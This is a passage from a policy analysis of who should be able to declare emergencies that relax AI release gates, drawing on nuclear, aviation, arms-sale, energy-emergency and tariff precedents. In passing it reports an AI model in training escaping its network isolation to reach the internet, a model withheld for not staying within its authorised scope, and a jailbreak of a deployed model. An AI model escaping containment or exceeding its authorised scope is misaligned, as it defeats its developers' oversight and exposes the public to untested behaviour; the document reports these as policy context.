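Ordinary amendments can have a similar effect without an emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before it activated one of its security standards for a new model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the dangers the standard addressed did not warrant protection against such insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, and outsiders could at least criticise them because Anthropic published them.

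### Pauses and a withheld model in 2026

Developers have also tightened their own gates, even when this delayed training or required more computing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company also put its largest training run on hold and required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs, although the system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing they need. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

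On September 20 an OpenAI model in training used a configuration flaw to get round its network isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news report, ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On September 28 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also described holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Press reports had said that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

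These decisions suggest that a developer doesn't always put revenue first. But they are weak evidence that a developer would refuse itself a profitable waiver, because they responded to emergencies that called for tighter controls. Carrying on after a public security breach would also have had a commercial cost. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

The summer also showed that a company's rules can change while it is applying them. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached "Critical", the framework's highest capability level. When it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, it had already determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that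 Astra was Critical and required stronger safeguards for its release. A developer that rewrites its rules while a model is waiting for release will find it hard to show that its plans for the model did not influence the rules, even when, as here, it is not obviously relaxing anything.

### Two rules that trust the operator

In some fields, US law lets operators depart from safety rules in an emergency. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets the operator of a nuclear plant take reasonable action outside its licence conditions when the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety". This applies only when there is no immediately apparent way to provide adequate or equivalent protection within the licence. Under paragraph (y), a senior operator who personally holds an NRC licence must ordinarily approve the departure before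 anyone acts. Separate rules require the plant to notify the NRC within an hour and send a written report within 60 days.

A pilot has similar authority under 14 CFR 91.3(b). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report only if the agency asks for one. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals against penalties, has refused to excuse deviations when the pilot's own carelessness created the emergency.

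Neither rule requires outside permission, because waiting for it could be fatal. The rules are also tolerable because the operator shares the danger. The pilot is on board and the senior operator is at the plant, so a bad decision may kill the person who makes it. Departing from the normal rules has little use except to deal with the danger, and a pilot who diverts to the nearest airport usually costs the airline money. The departure from the rules also ends with the emergency, since the ordinary rules apply again once the aircraft has landed. In the threshold model, the operator bears a large share of the harm and gains almost nothing privately.

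An AI developer fails most of these conditions. Its staff would not share the risk to patients in hospitals that connect an untested model to their systems. An early release that helps defenders also brings the developer revenue and publicity, so outsiders cannot easily tell which motive led to it. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot undo the release when the emergency ends. Many general releases would also fail the nuclear rule's requirement that no adequate alternative be apparent, because supervised access for a few defenders would often be enough. AI has no counterpart to the senior operator, whose personal licence the NRC can revoke. Anthropic appoints its own Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI appoints the members of its advisory group.

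The analogy fits much better when the developer's own model is the danger. If a model escapes during training, the developer is likely to see the problem first, and stopping the training costs it money. According to ITHome's account of OpenAI's November post, OpenAI can now stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a command, and no outside body could decide that fast. These are reasons to let the developer stop its own model, but they don't justify letting it release one.

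### The case for the developer

The developer's strongest claim to declare the emergency is that it knows the model before anyone else does. Its engineers know which tests remain and which of those matter for a proposed use, whereas an outside authority would have to ask them first. The developer can also act within hours, and it usually controls access to the model, so it could give twenty hospitals access in the morning and withdraw it in the evening if something went wrong.

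Company frameworks already provide for this kind of supply. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed limited access for vetted users whose legitimate work needs a dangerous capability, if the company could provide that access safely and with enough oversight. Version 2.2 of the policy allowed trusted users to receive a model with reduced safeguards if other controls gave equivalent assurance. OpenAI accepts vetting users as one way to show that it has reduced the risk of misuse. These provisions let the developer apply different safeguards depending on who receives the model, but the gate remains and the developer still has to test the model's capabilities. In an attack, the developer might therefore need only to decide quickly, without declaring an emergency.

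A developer that knows its model well may still know little about the emergency. It may not know how badly the hospitals are affected, whether a simpler repair exists, or whether the engineers can use the model safely. It is better placed to estimate the harm an early release might cause than the loss the release would prevent.

### The three cases

In Case A, independent investigators have confirmed the attack on the hospitals, so the developer cannot invent it. The competitor clauses would not help, because no rival is involved, and Anthropic's 2023 clause was meant for a global catastrophe. Supplying the model to vetted engineers is the better route, and the developer could probably arrange this faster than anyone else. If it charged only its costs, it would also have less to gain from exaggerating. A rule could borrow from the nuclear model by letting the developer supply the engineers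 without prior approval, requiring it to notify a regulator within an hour, and leaving the decision on general release to somebody else. The weak point would be the claim that the model can repair the flaw, because the developer would be assessing its own product.

In Case B, OpenAI could not honestly claim to have "rigorously" confirmed a rival's conduct from a secret, single-source report that it might not be allowed to read. But under Anthropic's current wording, the same report might be enough to end the company's belief that it has a significant lead, and therefore its promise to delay, although the board and the Trust might have to approve the decision. The 2023 clause would have required Anthropic to consult the government, but some officials in Case B are pressing for the release, so consulting them would add little protection.

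Neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI framework allows a waiver to meet a launch date, so a developer in Case C could not openly claim one. It would not need one, because OpenAI's chief executive can accept the remaining risk and approve a release, and any developer that designs its own tests can shorten them to fit the date. The aviation practice of not excusing self-created emergencies would rule out the waiver, but only if someone outside the company applied it.

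## Declaration by the executive

Someone outside the company could refuse a waiver that a developer wants in order to meet a launch date. The obvious candidate is the executive, meaning a president, a minister or an agency head acting for one of them. US presidents and cabinet secretaries have often declared emergencies that relaxed a legal check, so there is far more evidence about them than about AI developers.

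### The case for the executive and its critics

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors, defended executive emergency power in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They argue that governments always trade some liberty for security, and that an emergency changes how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Someone has to find the new balance quickly. The executive runs the intelligence agencies and can act within hours, while judges and legislators learn the facts late and mostly from the executive. Posner and Vermeule conclude that courts and Congress should largely defer to the executive until the emergency is over. They accept that presidents make mistakes, but doubt that a judge with less information would make fewer.

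These advantages would matter for a release gate too. Declaring an emergency on the first day of an attack can still prevent most of the loss. An official with a security clearance can compare a secret report about a rival's model with what the NSA has learned from examining domestic ones. Voters can also hold a president responsible as a single person, while committee members can blame each other.

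In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule argue that legal limits on modern presidents are weak and that elections and public opinion are the main restraints. A president who wants the public to believe a warning may choose to accept checks, for example by appointing members of the other party to examine the evidence.

*In Case of Emergency* (2009), by the political theorist Stephen Holmes, disputes the link between speed and discretion. Emergency room staff work under extreme time pressure, but they follow protocols they agreed on beforehand, because hurried people forget steps and misread what they see. People can also act faster when they don't have to invent a procedure. Holmes adds that when an executive keeps its reasoning secret, others can't correct it.

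In a 2008 review of *Terror in the Balance*, the legal scholar David Cole objected that governments tend to place the burdens of emergency measures on people with little political influence, such as foreign nationals. Elections do not protect those people well. The public as a whole would bear the risk of an untested AI model, so Cole's objection applies less directly to a release gate. But voters cannot punish a decision they don't know about, and a president may have left office before the harm appears.

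Secret intelligence can also mislead the bodies that defer to it. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The Justice Department admitted in 2011 that government lawyers had not told the justices about a Naval Intelligence report that contradicted the claim of a general threat.

In the threshold model, suppose an administration bears half of both the harm and the loss, and early release brings it political credit worth 6. Its threshold is then (10 − 6) / 50, or 8 percent, compared with 20 percent for society, so it may declare too readily even if it knows p better than anyone else. The history of emergency arms sales provides some evidence on whether an administration's better information outweighs its worse incentives.

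### The arms-sale emergency of May 2019

American law on arms exports contains a gate with an emergency provision. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) explains that the President must formally notify Congress of a large sale 30 days before concluding it, or 15 days before for NATO members and a few other allies. During that time Congress can pass a joint resolution to block the sale, but it has never stopped one this way. By custom, the State Department informs the relevant committees before the formal notice, and it generally does not proceed if a member raises serious concerns by placing a "hold" on the sale.

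Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President can waive the waiting period for an arms sale by stating that "an emergency exists" which requires the sale immediately "in the national security interests of the United States". He must give Congress a detailed justification that describes the emergency and the interests involved. The Act does not define an emergency. The President has delegated the power to the Secretary of State, whose department also negotiates with the buyers and wants the sales to go ahead.

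By late March 2019, members of Congress had placed holds that stopped 16 sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They objected mainly to the conduct of the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, whose air strikes had killed many civilians. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked his staff for ways to proceed, and on April 3 they proposed the emergency waiver. On May 4, after reading drafts of the certification and its justification, he told two bureaus to complete the process by May 24. He made the formal determination on the evening of May 23 and announced it the next day. It covered 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. Members had placed holds on 15 of these sales, and six of the holds had lasted more than a year.

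Pompeo cited the threat from Iran to justify the waiver. The Houthi movement in Yemen was firing Iranian drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Officials later said his formal decision coincided with increased Iranian threat activity. But 51 days passed between the first proposal and the announcement. If the State Department had sent Congress formal notices on April 3, the 30 days would have ended on May 3, the day before Pompeo set his deadline. The waiver therefore saved little time compared with the time the department spent preparing it, but it spared the administration a month of debate before the sales could proceed.

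Congress tried to stop the sales afterwards. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 in June, and the House passed three of the resolutions in July. President Trump vetoed those three on July 24, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes five days later.

The State Department's Office of Inspector General published its findings in August 2020 in *Review of the Department of State’s Role in Arms Transfers* (2020). The department had redacted parts of that version. Engel (2020), then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent the committee's members the full text, although the department also withheld parts of a classified annex from Congress. CNN (2020) compared the versions and reported that the redactions hid several references to how many of the transfers had taken place.

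The inspectors concluded that Pompeo had followed the legal procedure. They did not evaluate whether an emergency existed, because the Act does not define the term and gives the executive wide discretion. They found that the department had not fully assessed the risk of civilian casualties from the precision-guided bombs in the package, or taken measures to reduce it. The department disputed that it had to do so.

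The full text also shows that little of the equipment arrived quickly. When the inspectors did their work between October and December 2019, five to seven months after the certification, the buyers had received full delivery in four of the 22 cases. Of the $3.9 billion in sales between governments, contracts worth only $20 million had taken effect, and one buyer had rejected an offer. The department expected deliveries in five cases to begin in 2020 or later. JURIST's *US State Department did not evaluate civilian risk* (2020) cited the timeline and the slow deliveries as reasons to doubt that an emergency had required the waiver.

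The threat may have been real even though delivery was slow. In September 2019 an attack on a Saudi oil facility cut world output by 5 percent, and the United States blamed Iran. The more convincing criticism is that Pompeo overstated what immediate approval would achieve. In the threshold model, he may have been right about p and wrong about L. Precision-guided munitions were among the first items to arrive, so the case for immediate approval was stronger for some sales than for others. A declaration that covered each sale separately would have shown this difference.

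Two members of Congress questioned whether R. Clarke Cooper, the official responsible for arms transfers, had testified truthfully about the emergency. Cooper defended his testimony. The Arms Control Association reports that he also cited the UAE's new diplomatic relations with Israel as evidence that the sales had been wise. Those relations had no bearing on whether an emergency existed in May 2019, though they may have been a good reason to sell weapons to the UAE.

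The inspectors also had limited access to Pompeo, who had declared the emergency. They interviewed department staff 46 times, but he sent a written statement instead of meeting them. The administration removed Inspector General Steve Linick before the review was finished, and his successor recused himself and left it to a deputy. An inspector inside the executive can usefully establish dates and deliveries, but the executive can dismiss the inspector and redact the report.

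This is the closest precedent for an executive declaring an emergency to relax a release gate, because an official used an undefined emergency to shorten a review that was delaying a release. Unlike an AI release gate, the review was a political judgment by Congress, with no tests to complete. Weapons also take months to build and ship, and Congress can pass a law to stop a sale at any time before delivery. A developer can deliver an AI model on the day of the declaration, so a review that starts afterward would often come too late.

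### Later uses of the arms-sale waiver

The Inspector General counted three presidents who had used this waiver between the 1970s and 2019. Secretaries of State from both parties have used it much more often since then.

| Date | Declarant | Recipients | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Jimmy Carter | North Yemen | Engel |
| 1984 | Ronald Reagan | Saudi Arabia | Engel |
| 1990 | George H. W. Bush | Saudi Arabia | Engel |
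| May 2019 | Mike Pompeo | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Jordan | Engel |
| April 2022 | Antony Blinken | Ukraine | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2023 (twice) | Antony Blinken | Israel | Congressional Research Service |
| April and May 2024 | Antony Blinken | Ukraine | Congressional Research Service |
| February 2025 | Marco Rubio | Israel | Congressional Research Service |
| March 6, 2026 | Marco Rubio | Israel | Congressional Research Service |
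| March 19, 2026 | Marco Rubio | UAE, Jordan, Kuwait | Congressional Research Service |

In May 2026 the administration used the waiver again, for $8.6 billion in sales to Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE, according to Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026). That brought the total to ten uses in seven years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the war with Iran were certainly emergencies for the countries under attack, so more frequent use does not show that the declarations were false. But the test lets a Secretary of State treat each war as a reason to waive review of whatever sales are pending.

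The 2026 sales raised the same doubt about delivery as the 2019 sales. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane*, nearly all the announcements indicated that manufacturers still had to produce the weapons, though some bombs for Israel would come from existing stocks. Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center, a research institute, told the magazine that skipping a 15-to-30-day review for such slow deliveries suggested a wish to avoid scrutiny. Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* reported that the Gulf sales in March consisted of 11 packages, some of which officials had never formally submitted to Congress.

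Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the May declaration an emergency "of the administration's own making" (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls Out Trump Admin*, 2026). He said that only one of the cases contained weapons ready for immediate export. The urgency came from a war with Iran that the United States had chosen to fight. The Gulf states still needed air defences however that war had begun, so the origin of the urgency is a better reason to examine each sale than to refuse them all. The value of the May waiver is also disputed, with Meeks putting it at over $25 billion, about three times the figure in Breaking Defense.

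The power to waive a check can weaken it even when nobody uses that power. In September 2026 Meeks placed a hold on a $2.8 billion sale of 40,000 heavy bombs to Israel. The Los Angeles Times' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026) noted that his objection probably would not matter, because Rubio could declare another emergency. If a minister can waive an AI review, the reviewer may have similar difficulty persuading a developer to accept the findings.

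### The 2025 energy emergency

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156. He used the National Emergencies Act, which lets a president activate special powers contained in other laws. In the order, he described the country's energy supply as far too inadequate and warned that demand from "the next generation of technology" would make the situation worse. Three days later, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would require much more electricity and that he would use the emergency to get power plants approved quickly.

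The order told agencies to find and use any emergency powers that could speed up energy projects, including emergency procedures under the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. In April 2025 the Interior Department adopted procedures that cut environmental assessments to about 14 days and full environmental impact statements to about 28 days. These reviews usually take many months, and a full statement can take years. The department then approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review.

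Shortening an environmental review resembles relaxing an AI release gate more closely than the arms sales do, because officials kept the check but compressed it, as a developer does when it fits a month of safety tests into a week. An environmental review can also reveal harm that nobody can reverse once the project has begun. But mines and power stations take years to build, so shortening the review by a few months rarely helps in a crisis that has already started.

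Washington and 14 other states sued in May 2025, arguing that the emergency was a pretext because American energy production was at a record high. They also noted that the order's definition of energy left out wind and solar power, which a government facing a real shortage would presumably want. In their view, agencies should reserve emergency procedures for events such as hurricanes and oil spills.

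The administration could point to rising electricity consumption after two decades of little growth, partly because of data centres, and to regional grid operators' warnings of possible shortages. But the ordinary response to a forecast of high demand in several years' time would be legislation to speed up permits, which Congress had time to pass. Treating a long-term trend as an emergency also makes it hard to say when the emergency ends. An advocate of relaxing AI gates could likewise call competition with China an emergency, and that competition has no obvious end either.

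The exclusion of wind and solar is useful evidence because outsiders can assess it without secret information. An executive that declares an emergency but refuses remedies that would help with it probably has another purpose. The equivalent for AI would be an official who cites an attack on hospitals to justify releasing one company's model but ignores a rival's model that has already passed its tests.

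Earlier rulings make such a declaration harder to challenge. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020), a federal district judge in Washington, D.C. considered the emergency that Trump declared in 2019 to pay for a border wall. The judge held that whether a national emergency existed was a political question that a court could not decide, partly because Congress had never defined the term. Opponents of an energy project may therefore do better to argue that the particular statute does not allow the shortcut than to deny that there is an emergency.

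### The Supreme Court's ruling on emergency tariffs

The Supreme Court took a similar approach in its 2026 decision on tariffs. In 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs to address them. He did so under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives presidents broad economic powers in an emergency. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) reports that the rates he displayed in April 2025 included 34 percent for China and 46 percent for Vietnam.

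On February 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise a president to impose tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the core of the Court's reasoning distinguished the power to "regulate" imports, which IEEPA gives the President, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives Congress. The decision invalidated both sets of tariffs that the lower court had struck down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

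The Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gave no power to impose tariffs in any emergency, so it did not need to decide whether trade deficits were an emergency. An emergency declaration can remain in force after a court strikes down measures taken under it. Trump had also declared an emergency over Cuba and imposed tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. After the ruling, he ended those tariffs but kept the emergency in force, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

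The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* gives the example of a future president who declares a climate-related emergency and bans imports of petrol-driven cars, and suggests that a ruling for Trump would have allowed this. It is unclear whether the ruling against him prevents it. IEEPA expressly lets a president prohibit imports of foreign property in an emergency, so a court might find that the law authorises the ban and still decline to examine the emergency.

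For an AI release gate, this suggests that courts would enforce limits on what an emergency declaration can do more reliably than the conditions for making one. If a statute let the President shorten a review by ten days in an emergency, a developer's competitor or a public-interest group with standing could probably challenge a complete waiver. It would have much less chance of proving that there was no emergency. Congress could improve those chances by defining the emergency by facts a court can check and stating that courts may review the finding. Otherwise, the limits on what a declaration can do will provide most of the legal protection.

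### Executive waivers for the government's own AI

The executive can already waive AI rules in several ways, but these waivers apply to the government's own use of AI systems. None of them lets a developer release a model to the public before completing a required check.

The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review "in cases of urgent military need", a term the directive does not define, but the weapon must still pass a separate legal review. An AI release clause could likewise give the waiver power to one senior official outside the development team and exclude some checks from it, such as tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons.

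In civilian agencies, the relevant rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It requires testing before use and other precautions for "high-impact" AI, whose output can significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution for a specific application after assessing the risks in writing. The officer must find that taking the precaution would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. Agencies must track their waivers and report them to OMB.

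The first ground in M-25-21 is a good criterion because it requires the officer to compare the risk of waiving a check with the risk of keeping it, much as in the threshold model. The second is looser, and an agency that wants a system will find it easier to claim that its operations are critical. The officer also works for the agency that would benefit from the waiver.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is more general. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, and set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not fully behave as their users intend. An officer who accepts that need not show that a particular situation is urgent, because competition makes every situation urgent. Anthropic's promise to delay only while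 it has a significant lead has a similar weakness.

In June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons and told agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly restrict lawful government uses. The last instruction could matter for a release gate, because a developer whose largest customer is a government that objects to restrictions may be slow to tell that government its model needs more testing.

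### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Ten days after signing Executive Order 14409, which ruled out mandatory licensing, the administration restricted two AI models already in use. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Officials were tightening controls, and they used ordinary export-control powers without declaring a national emergency, but the case still shows how an executive behaves when it can act urgently without a published standard.

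Officials acted fast. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around the safeguards that stop it from helping with dangerous tasks. The company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says the order came at the end of a 24-hour scramble. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

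The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export.

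Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted, so outsiders had to judge the dispute mainly from what Anthropic and unnamed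 officials told the press.

The standard for lifting the order seems to have changed during the negotiations. Lau and colleagues report that White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could give one. On June 26 the department let about 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. The next day Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what the government had required of Anthropic.

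Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. It had also blocked the jailbreak that prompted the order. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger had fallen or officials had settled for less than they first demanded.

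The shutdown lasted 18 days by Rasser's count, which ends when the order was withdrawn on June 30. It lasted 19 days if counted to July 1, when customers got Fable 5 back, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, and the department withdrew the order a week later. Courts will often struggle to rule on an emergency measure while it is still in force, and a declaration that relaxes a release gate could have its full effect in less time than this shutdown lasted.

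Officials had acted on a report from Amazon about Anthropic. Amazon's findings may have been right, but Rasser notes that it remains unclear whether any third party validated them. Relations between the government and Anthropic were also bad before the order. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Rasser does not claim that the order was retaliation, but argues that the government needed a structured process even if its technical case was sound.

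An opponent of the June order published a detailed objection on the day it took effect. But if officials used the same discretion to relax a gate, the developer that benefited would not object.

### The three cases

The executive is a strong candidate to declare the emergency in Case A. Cybersecurity agencies can confirm the attack on the hospitals without relying on the developer, and a president or minister can coordinate the hospitals, the software's maker and the engineers. The June order shows that officials can decide within a day, but also that urgent decisions can neglect defenders. Mythos 5 users who protected critical infrastructure lost access for two weeks before the government made an exception. An executive clause for Case A would work best if officials agreed in advance on how to choose and supervise the defenders who would receive the model.

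The executive has its greatest advantage in Case B, and the public is least protected. Only officials can read the secret report about the rival's model, and some of them already want the domestic model released. They could describe the rival accurately and still fail to explain what the release would achieve, as Pompeo did with weapons that would take months to arrive. A court would probably not examine whether the emergency was real. If the law left "emergency" undefined, as it does for arms sales, an inspector might later be able to confirm only that the official had completed the paperwork correctly.

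In Case C, an executive has no launch date of its own, so it could refuse the waiver more easily than the developer could. But an administration may want the launch to help economic growth, national prestige or a friendly company. The energy order shows how an official could justify the waiver by treating the country's technological lead as a matter of national security and a long-term trend as an emergency.

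## Declaration by the legislature

A legislature could refuse to treat a long-term trend as an emergency, and it would usually have to debate the question in public. How well it can restrain an executive depends mostly on when it votes. The law can require the legislature to declare the emergency before anyone relaxes the AI release gate. The law can also let the executive declare first and require the legislature's approval within days, or leave the declaration to the executive and give the legislature only the power to end it.

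The timing of the legislature's vote matters because legislatures often fail to reach a decision. If the law requires the legislature to approve an emergency beforehand or within days, the gate stays in force or returns when the legislature deadlocks. If the legislature can only vote to end an emergency already declared, deadlock leaves the gate relaxed. American law on national emergencies relies on Congress to end them, and Congress has rarely done so.

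### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that about 470 provisions of federal law gave the executive extra powers in an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2020) explains that the President must now formally declare an emergency and specify which statutory powers he will use. An emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress also gave itself the power to end one by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but the President does not sign.

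In 1983 the Supreme Court removed Congress's power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution. In *INS v. Chadha*, the House of Representatives had overruled the immigration authorities' decision to let a former student, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President, who may veto it. Concurrent resolutions are not presented to the President, so Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) points out that ending an emergency against the President's wishes now takes two thirds of both houses. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators.

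Congress never voted to end an emergency in its first four decades under the Act, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. It first did so in 2019, when the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end President Trump's border-wall emergency, with 12 Republican senators in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's attempt to override him got 248 votes, well short of two thirds. Both houses voted again in September to end the emergency, and he vetoed that resolution too. His vetoes also preserved the 2019 arms sales against opposition in Congress.

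Congress has ended a national emergency once, in April 2023, when President Biden signed a joint resolution terminating the Covid-19 emergency. His administration had already planned to end it the following month. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Its notes on renewals indicate that about 47 were still in force, though the status of a few is unclear. Little (2025) traces an unbroken state of emergency back to November 1979, when Jimmy Carter declared one in response to the Iran hostage crisis. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the declaration.

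Renewal requires only a notice in the Federal Register and a message to Congress. Trump used this procedure in March 2026 to extend the trade-deficit emergency (House record, congress.wiki, 2026), although a month earlier the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs he imposed under it. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) describes a day in November when the House met for two minutes, the Senate met for 29 seconds, and the Congressional Record published four emergency renewals.

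The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* notes that earlier reports found no evidence that Congress was doing this properly. It also quotes Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who said in 2017 that such powers were meant to last only until Congress had time to act, and that Congress had had plenty of time since 2001.

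A deadline protects a legislature from the executive only if the legislature's own majority wants to keep it. Under the Act, a House committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency, so its leaders cannot block it by doing nothing. But in March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China.

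An AI law that let the President waive a gate "during a national emergency" would give little protection, because he could use an emergency already in effect. The Brennan Center's list includes one over malicious cyber activity that dates from April 2015 and that Trump renewed in March 2026. The President would only have to name the waiver among the powers he was using. According to Diamond, nearly 100 emergency provisions already work in much this way, with no meaningful condition beyond the declaration. One of them, in the Defense Production Act, removes limits on the President's power to direct investment in domestic industry. Trump gained access to it by declaring an energy emergency.

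### Bills that would require approval

Several reform bills would make an emergency lapse unless Congress approved it. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, which has had bipartisan support, a declaration would expire after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution of approval, and each annual renewal would need another. According to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, this bill and the similar REPUBLIC Act would also require the President to describe the circumstances, estimate how long the emergency would last, and report on it every six months.

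The President could not veto a failure to approve, so the reform would restore much of what Congress lost in *Chadha*. For example, the border emergency that Trump declared on February 15, 2019, would almost certainly have lapsed in March under a 30-day approval rule, because majorities in both houses had voted to end it by March 14.

A rule that requires the legislature to approve an emergency still needs to guarantee a vote. In the Senate, ending debate on ordinary legislation takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could block approval of an emergency that most members thought genuine. In 2026, Trump imposed replacement tariffs under a law that limits them to 150 days unless an Act of Congress extends them. *Messy tariffs send Capitol Hill scrambling* (Everett, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about whether an extension would need 60 votes. A drafter can avoid that dispute by specifying the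 majority required, limiting debate and requiring a vote by a fixed day.

A 30-day deadline for legislative approval would be far too long for an AI release gate, because a developer could publish a model's weights within an hour of the declaration. Approval within days works better when the declaration allows only supervised access for a few defenders, because the developer can switch off that access if the vote fails.

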